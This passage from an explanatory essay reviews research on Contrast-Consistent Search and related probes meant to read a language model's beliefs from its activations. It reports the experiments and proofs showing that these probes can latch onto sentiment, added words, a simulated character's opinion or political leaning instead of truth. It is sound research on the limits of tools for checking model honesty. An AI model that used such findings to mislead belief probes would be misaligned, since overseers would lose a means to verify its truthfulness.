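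Roger's accuracy figures can't show whether there is one truth direction or many either. Two probes that are right on 92% and 91% of the questions are wrong on 8% and 9%, so they disagree on at most 17%, even if they never make the same mistake. They therefore agree on between 83% and 99%. This high agreement follows from their accuracy on questions with known answers, and it doesn't limit how often they would disagree about questions that people can't check. Bao and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their supervised probes, which they think likely capture the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts.

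In another exchange under the post, a commenter asked whether combining the 20 probes would work better than using the best one. Roger expected little gain, because a combination of linear probes is also a linear probe, which training could have found directly. Someone pointed out in response that combining probes often helps on new questions, because their separate mistakes average out. This would have been easy to test, and a clear improvement would have shown that the probes make different mistakes, though only on questions with known answers.

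Later work with supervised probes shows that directions can agree almost perfectly on one kind of statement and give opposite answers on another. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From the fourth of the model's 32 layers on, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of this kind. But on negated statements ("The city of Paris is not in Australia."), the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to zero, so they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers worked on both kinds.

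The researchers explain this with two directions, a general one that tracks truth and another that reverses when a statement contains "not". At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation, compared with about 10% for the general direction. Each accounted for about 33% at layer 12, and the general direction dominated in later layers. Testing only affirmative statements in the early layers would not have revealed the problem.

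This case is fairly encouraging for Burns, because there are only two candidates and a few negated statements are enough to choose between them. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which compares a full linear probe with a single direction in small language models, reports a less encouraging result. The more facts a model cannot produce, the further the single direction falls behind the full probe.

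## Does the probe find what the model believes?

Roger confirmed that a single CCS probe can answer many kinds of questions, but he left open whether its answers are the model's beliefs. Burns and colleagues had hoped they were, because truth follows logical rules and the group expected few other features in a model to do so. This argument works only if CCS finds its direction because of these rules and the rules exclude most other features. Later research casts doubt on both assumptions.

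### How much the consistency rule contributes

The original paper compared CCS with a cruder method, principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the direction of greatest variation. On average, PCA was only about one percentage point less accurate than CCS. PCA was better in RoBERTa (65.7% against 62.1%), while CCS was better in T5 (71.5% against 68.3%) and UnifiedQA (82.1% against 78.8%). In May 2023 the researcher Scott Emmons pointed out how small the average gap is. Farquhar and colleagues agree with him that the contrast pairs seem to account for much of CCS's performance and that the consistency loss may not matter much.

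PCA on pairs can find many things besides truth. In 2016, Bolukbasi and co-authors used it on ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he", to find a gender direction in word embeddings.

However, PCA doesn't do without the consistency rule altogether. Let X be the score that a direction gives to the "Yes" text of a pair and Y the score it gives to the "No" text. Normalisation makes the average of each zero, so the variance that PCA maximises is

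Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which is a form of confidence. The last term adds to the total when the two scores have opposite signs, which is a form of consistency. A pair with scores of 1 and −1 contributes 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, a pair with 1 and 1 contributes 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and a pair with 0.1 and −0.1 contributes 0.04. Schouten and Bloem credit this decomposition to Belrose and co-authors.

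PCA on the differences rewards opposite scores, as CCS does, and this weakens one of the arguments against CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA give the same answers more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. They took this as a sign that the consistency rule does little, since PCA "ignores it entirely". Because both methods reward opposite scores, the agreement is less surprising than they suggest.

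Schouten and Bloem tested the two terms of the CCS loss more directly by training probes on Llama-2-7B with one term missing. These are the average accuracies:

| Dataset | Full CCS | Confidence term only | Consistency term only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| City locations | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Product reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
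| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The consistency term, which was supposed to pick out truth, does badly on its own. A direction along which the activations hardly vary can satisfy it, because every score is then close to zero, which makes every probability close to 0.5 and the sum of each pair close to one. Preventing the probe from shrinking to zero, or from using directions with no variation at all, didn't help.

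A probe trained on the confidence term alone does well, although in the original method it could satisfy that term by labelling every text false. Schouten and Bloem's probes couldn't do this, because they had no constant b and the activations were centred on zero. Such a probe can produce extreme probabilities only by using a direction along which the activations vary a lot, and in contrast pairs that direction often separates right answers from wrong ones.

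On some datasets, the accuracy of CCS depends on its random starting point. On SNLI, a dataset of inferences between sentences, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%, and on COPA from 51% to 68%. On product reviews, by contrast, CCS reached 94% from all 30 starting points.

To find out what was going wrong, Schouten and Bloem reformulated CCS as an eigenvalue problem, which gives a ranked list of directions instead of a single one. On COPA, the top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. For example, in a question about what happened after a man cut in front of the speaker in a long line, "I confronted him" scored 2.3 and "I smiled at him" scored −2.9, though the first is correct. The second direction predicted the correct answers with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run.

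Sentiment happened to differ between the two answers in COPA and was more prominent than truth, although no one had added it to confuse the method. Schouten and Bloem also noticed that CCS was unreliable on datasets where no single direction stood out from the others. Researchers can use this as a warning sign without needing labels, but it doesn't show which direction is truth.

### Any yes-or-no classification can have a perfect loss

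In December 2023 Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, proved that the CCS loss doesn't favour truth over any other way of sorting questions into two groups. Let h(q) be any rule that gives each question q a 0 or a 1. It could be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. Now define a probe by

p⁺ = h(q)  and  p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

Both terms of the loss are zero:

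consistency = [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

confidence = [min(h(q), 1 − h(q))]² = 0

The confidence term is zero because either h(q) or 1 − h(q) must be zero. The probe's averaged answer is ½ [h(q) + h(q)] = h(q), so it reproduces the rule exactly. This probe answers "Yes" to "Are cats mammals?" with complete confidence and perfect consistency, but only because the question has 14 letters.

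A companion theorem covers imperfect probes. Any probe can be turned into one that gives any other classification of the questions by replacing p with 1 − p in both halves of each pair where the original probe disagrees with that classification. The new probe has the same loss, provided that the confidence term treats zero and one alike, as it does in Farquhar and colleagues' version.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but they don't show that CCS would learn them. CCS uses linear probes, and a model may have no direction that represents the number of letters in a question. On the training questions, though, requiring the probe to be linear restricts it very little. With 600 training questions in a single wording, GPT-J produces 1,200 lists of 4,096 activations. If those lists are linearly independent, a linear probe can reach a loss close to zero for any classification of the 600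 questions that uses both answers.

What CCS learns must therefore depend on something besides the logic of its loss, such as which features are prominent in the activations and how training searches among them. Its accuracy on standard datasets is still evidence about these models, but the consistency rule gives no reason to expect the same accuracy on other questions.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

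Farquhar and colleagues then tested which feature CCS finds when more than one is available. They used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. For a random half of the reviews, they added "Banana" to the end of both texts in the contrast pair, after "positive" or "negative". For the rest, they added "Shed". They trained each type of probe with 50 random seeds.

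The unsupervised methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, when the words were added. PCA and k-means, a standard clustering method, instead separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews. CCS's results varied with the random seed, but a substantial number of its probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

At first this seems impossible. Both halves of a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detects "Banana" gives both the same probability, which is exactly what the consistency term penalises. A commenter on the researchers' announcement of the paper raised this objection. Rohin Shah, one of the co-authors, replied that CCS had learned a combination of the added word and the answer:

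| End of the text | Detects "Banana" | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 1 | 0 |
| positive. Shed | 0 | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 0 | 1 |

The combination gives opposite values to the two halves of every pair, so its loss is zero. Normalisation prevents a linear probe from reading the answer word, but it doesn't remove the combination, because the combination averages 0.5 in both the "positive" and the "negative" texts.

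The reply depends on the model representing this combination along its own direction, because no weighted sum of a "Banana" feature and a "positive" feature can produce it. The commenter, Sam Marks, found it hard to believe that models do this for arbitrary pairs of features. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024), he tried to prove Shah wrong but concluded that Shah was right. He gave Llama-2-13B statements about cities, some beginning with "Alice:" and others with "Bob:", and some containing "not". A linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether a statement contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not". When he shuffled the model's weights, the probe did no better than the 75% it could get without such a direction, so the direction must come from training. Marks had no explanation that satisfied him.

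Shah's answer also shows why better normalisation would be hard to design. The correct answer to a film-review question is a combination of the same kind, because it depends on whether the word "positive" or "negative" matches the review. CCS looks for something in the text that the answer word can match or fail to match, which could be the review, an arbitrary code using the words "banana" and "shed", or someone's opinion. A normalisation that removed all such combinations would also remove the correct answer.

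In the next experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. Before the answer, it included her opinion of the review, chosen at random to be positive or negative. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model tuned to follow instructions, was more resistant, but its probes also predicted her opinion once the prompt repeated it several times.

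The experiment shows that CCS can miss the correct answer, but it doesn't show that CCS picks up the beliefs of a character the model is simulating, such as Alice, which would be the kind of truth-like feature Burns had warned about. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only detect whether the word for Alice's opinion and the word at the end are the same, a simpler explanation that fits the results equally well.

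A further test removed this shortcut. Alice had to choose the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt showed that she always answered wrongly when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt didn't give her answer to the final question. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer, while they remained fairly accurate on other topics. This is better evidence that CCS can follow a character's point of view, but PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answers, and T5-FLAN-XXL didn't show the effect. The team also looked for probes that picked up mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, but the ones it found were inconsistent and inaccurate.

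The wording of ordinary questions also affected accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the unsupervised methods were more accurate when the prompt asked Chinchilla to interpret each question literally and answer carefully. The effect was less systematic in other models. If a probe detects the model's own belief, an instruction like this shouldn't change its answer, and no one can say in advance which wording reveals the belief.

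Five of the researchers thought it more than 95% likely that CCS would not directly help put alignment strategies into practice, and about 70% likely that the same was true of unsupervised consistency methods in general. They saw no evidence that the model's own knowledge was among the features CCS had recovered.

One reader doubted that a model like Chinchilla has knowledge of its own to recover, since it learns only to imitate people who write text. Another replied with a story in which a mother bakes cookies, the father secretly eats them all, and the children run to the kitchen expecting to find some. To predict the next sentence, a model has to represent that the cookies are gone, although the children believe otherwise. Tracking the facts separately from the characters' beliefs is useful for prediction, as Burns had argued. This makes it plausible that a feature for truth exists, but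 it doesn't show that this feature is the most prominent one.

### Distractions that real data might contain

Real questions don't end in an added word like "Banana", so Canavan and colleagues, including Roger, built tests with features that might plausibly compete with truth in real data. They compared unsupervised probes, prompting, and probes trained with labels on an easy task. They also included random probes as a baseline, as Roger had in his reassessment.

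One test gave Llama 3.1 8B a maths problem with a correct and an incorrect solution and asked which was better. The prompt added that a professor had given an answer, which matched one of the solutions at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. They mostly stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the researchers instead changed the punctuation of one solution, and within 2 points when the researchers changed its tense. The researchers attribute the difference to the professor's opinion being more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. Laurito and co-authors had proposed dealing with such features by grouping similar contrast pairs and normalising each group separately, but this didn't appreciably help here.

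Another test used statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement had one label for whether it was correct and another for whether it was left-wing or right-wing. The two labels were uncorrelated, so a probe for one feature couldn't score well by finding the other. Roger's experiments lacked this kind of data. With a prompt about political leaning, every method's answers mostly matched political leaning. With a prompt about factual correctness, the answers still matched political leaning better than correctness for every method except combinations of many PCA directions.

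Prompting failed here as well as probing, so the problem isn't specific to CCS. But the result doesn't show that the model knew the right answers. A model of this size may not know whether many of the politicians' claims are correct, and political leaning may be the clearest thing it can detect in them.

The last test bears on Burns's idea of recognising the model's belief by its confidence on questions that no human can answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political value judgements, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental, which have no factual answer. A good method should give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the politics. They measured this by

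relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(M)

where G is the set of scores on the maths, and M is an equal mixture of the maths and political scores. The measure is 1 if every political claim gets the average maths score, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

In Llama 3.1 70B, every unsupervised method and every method trained on an easy task stayed below 0.6, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. If the two sets have the same average, a value below 0.6 means that the political scores vary at least two-thirds as much as the maths scores. A probe may therefore give confident scores on questions with no correct answer, so confidence is a poor guide to whether it has found a belief about facts. The mixture is artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, and CCS partly separated the examples by dataset.

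### From activations back to answers

By January 2024, CCS had lost much of its early appeal. A long assessment on the forum LessWrong that month concluded that the basic method did not look particularly promising for eliciting knowledge, and that most of its success came from contrast pairs rather than the loss. It still praised Burns for trying a simple experiment on a problem others had thought too hard, and encouraged more work on it. One reader replied that many people had dramatically overrated the original results.

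Some of the same researchers later returned to working with the model's outputs. In June 2025, Wen and co-authors, including Burns, published *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their algorithm searches for a set of true/false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. Canavan and colleagues report that training a model on these labels worked as well as training it on the correct labels when the training sets were small.

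Shrivastava and co-authors, including Roger, tried a simpler method in January 2026. They put a few labelled examples into the prompt, had the model label new ones, used those labels in the next round of prompts, and repeated this several times. The labels were about as accurate as those from Wen's algorithm and took much less compute to produce.

Both methods are designed to give accurate answers, and neither is presented as a way to locate a belief in the activations. They also rely on the model's outputs, which CCS was meant to avoid. The simpler method still had the problem of misplaced confidence. In the test that mixed maths with politics, it separated right from wrong solutions well but also gave confident predictions about the political claims.
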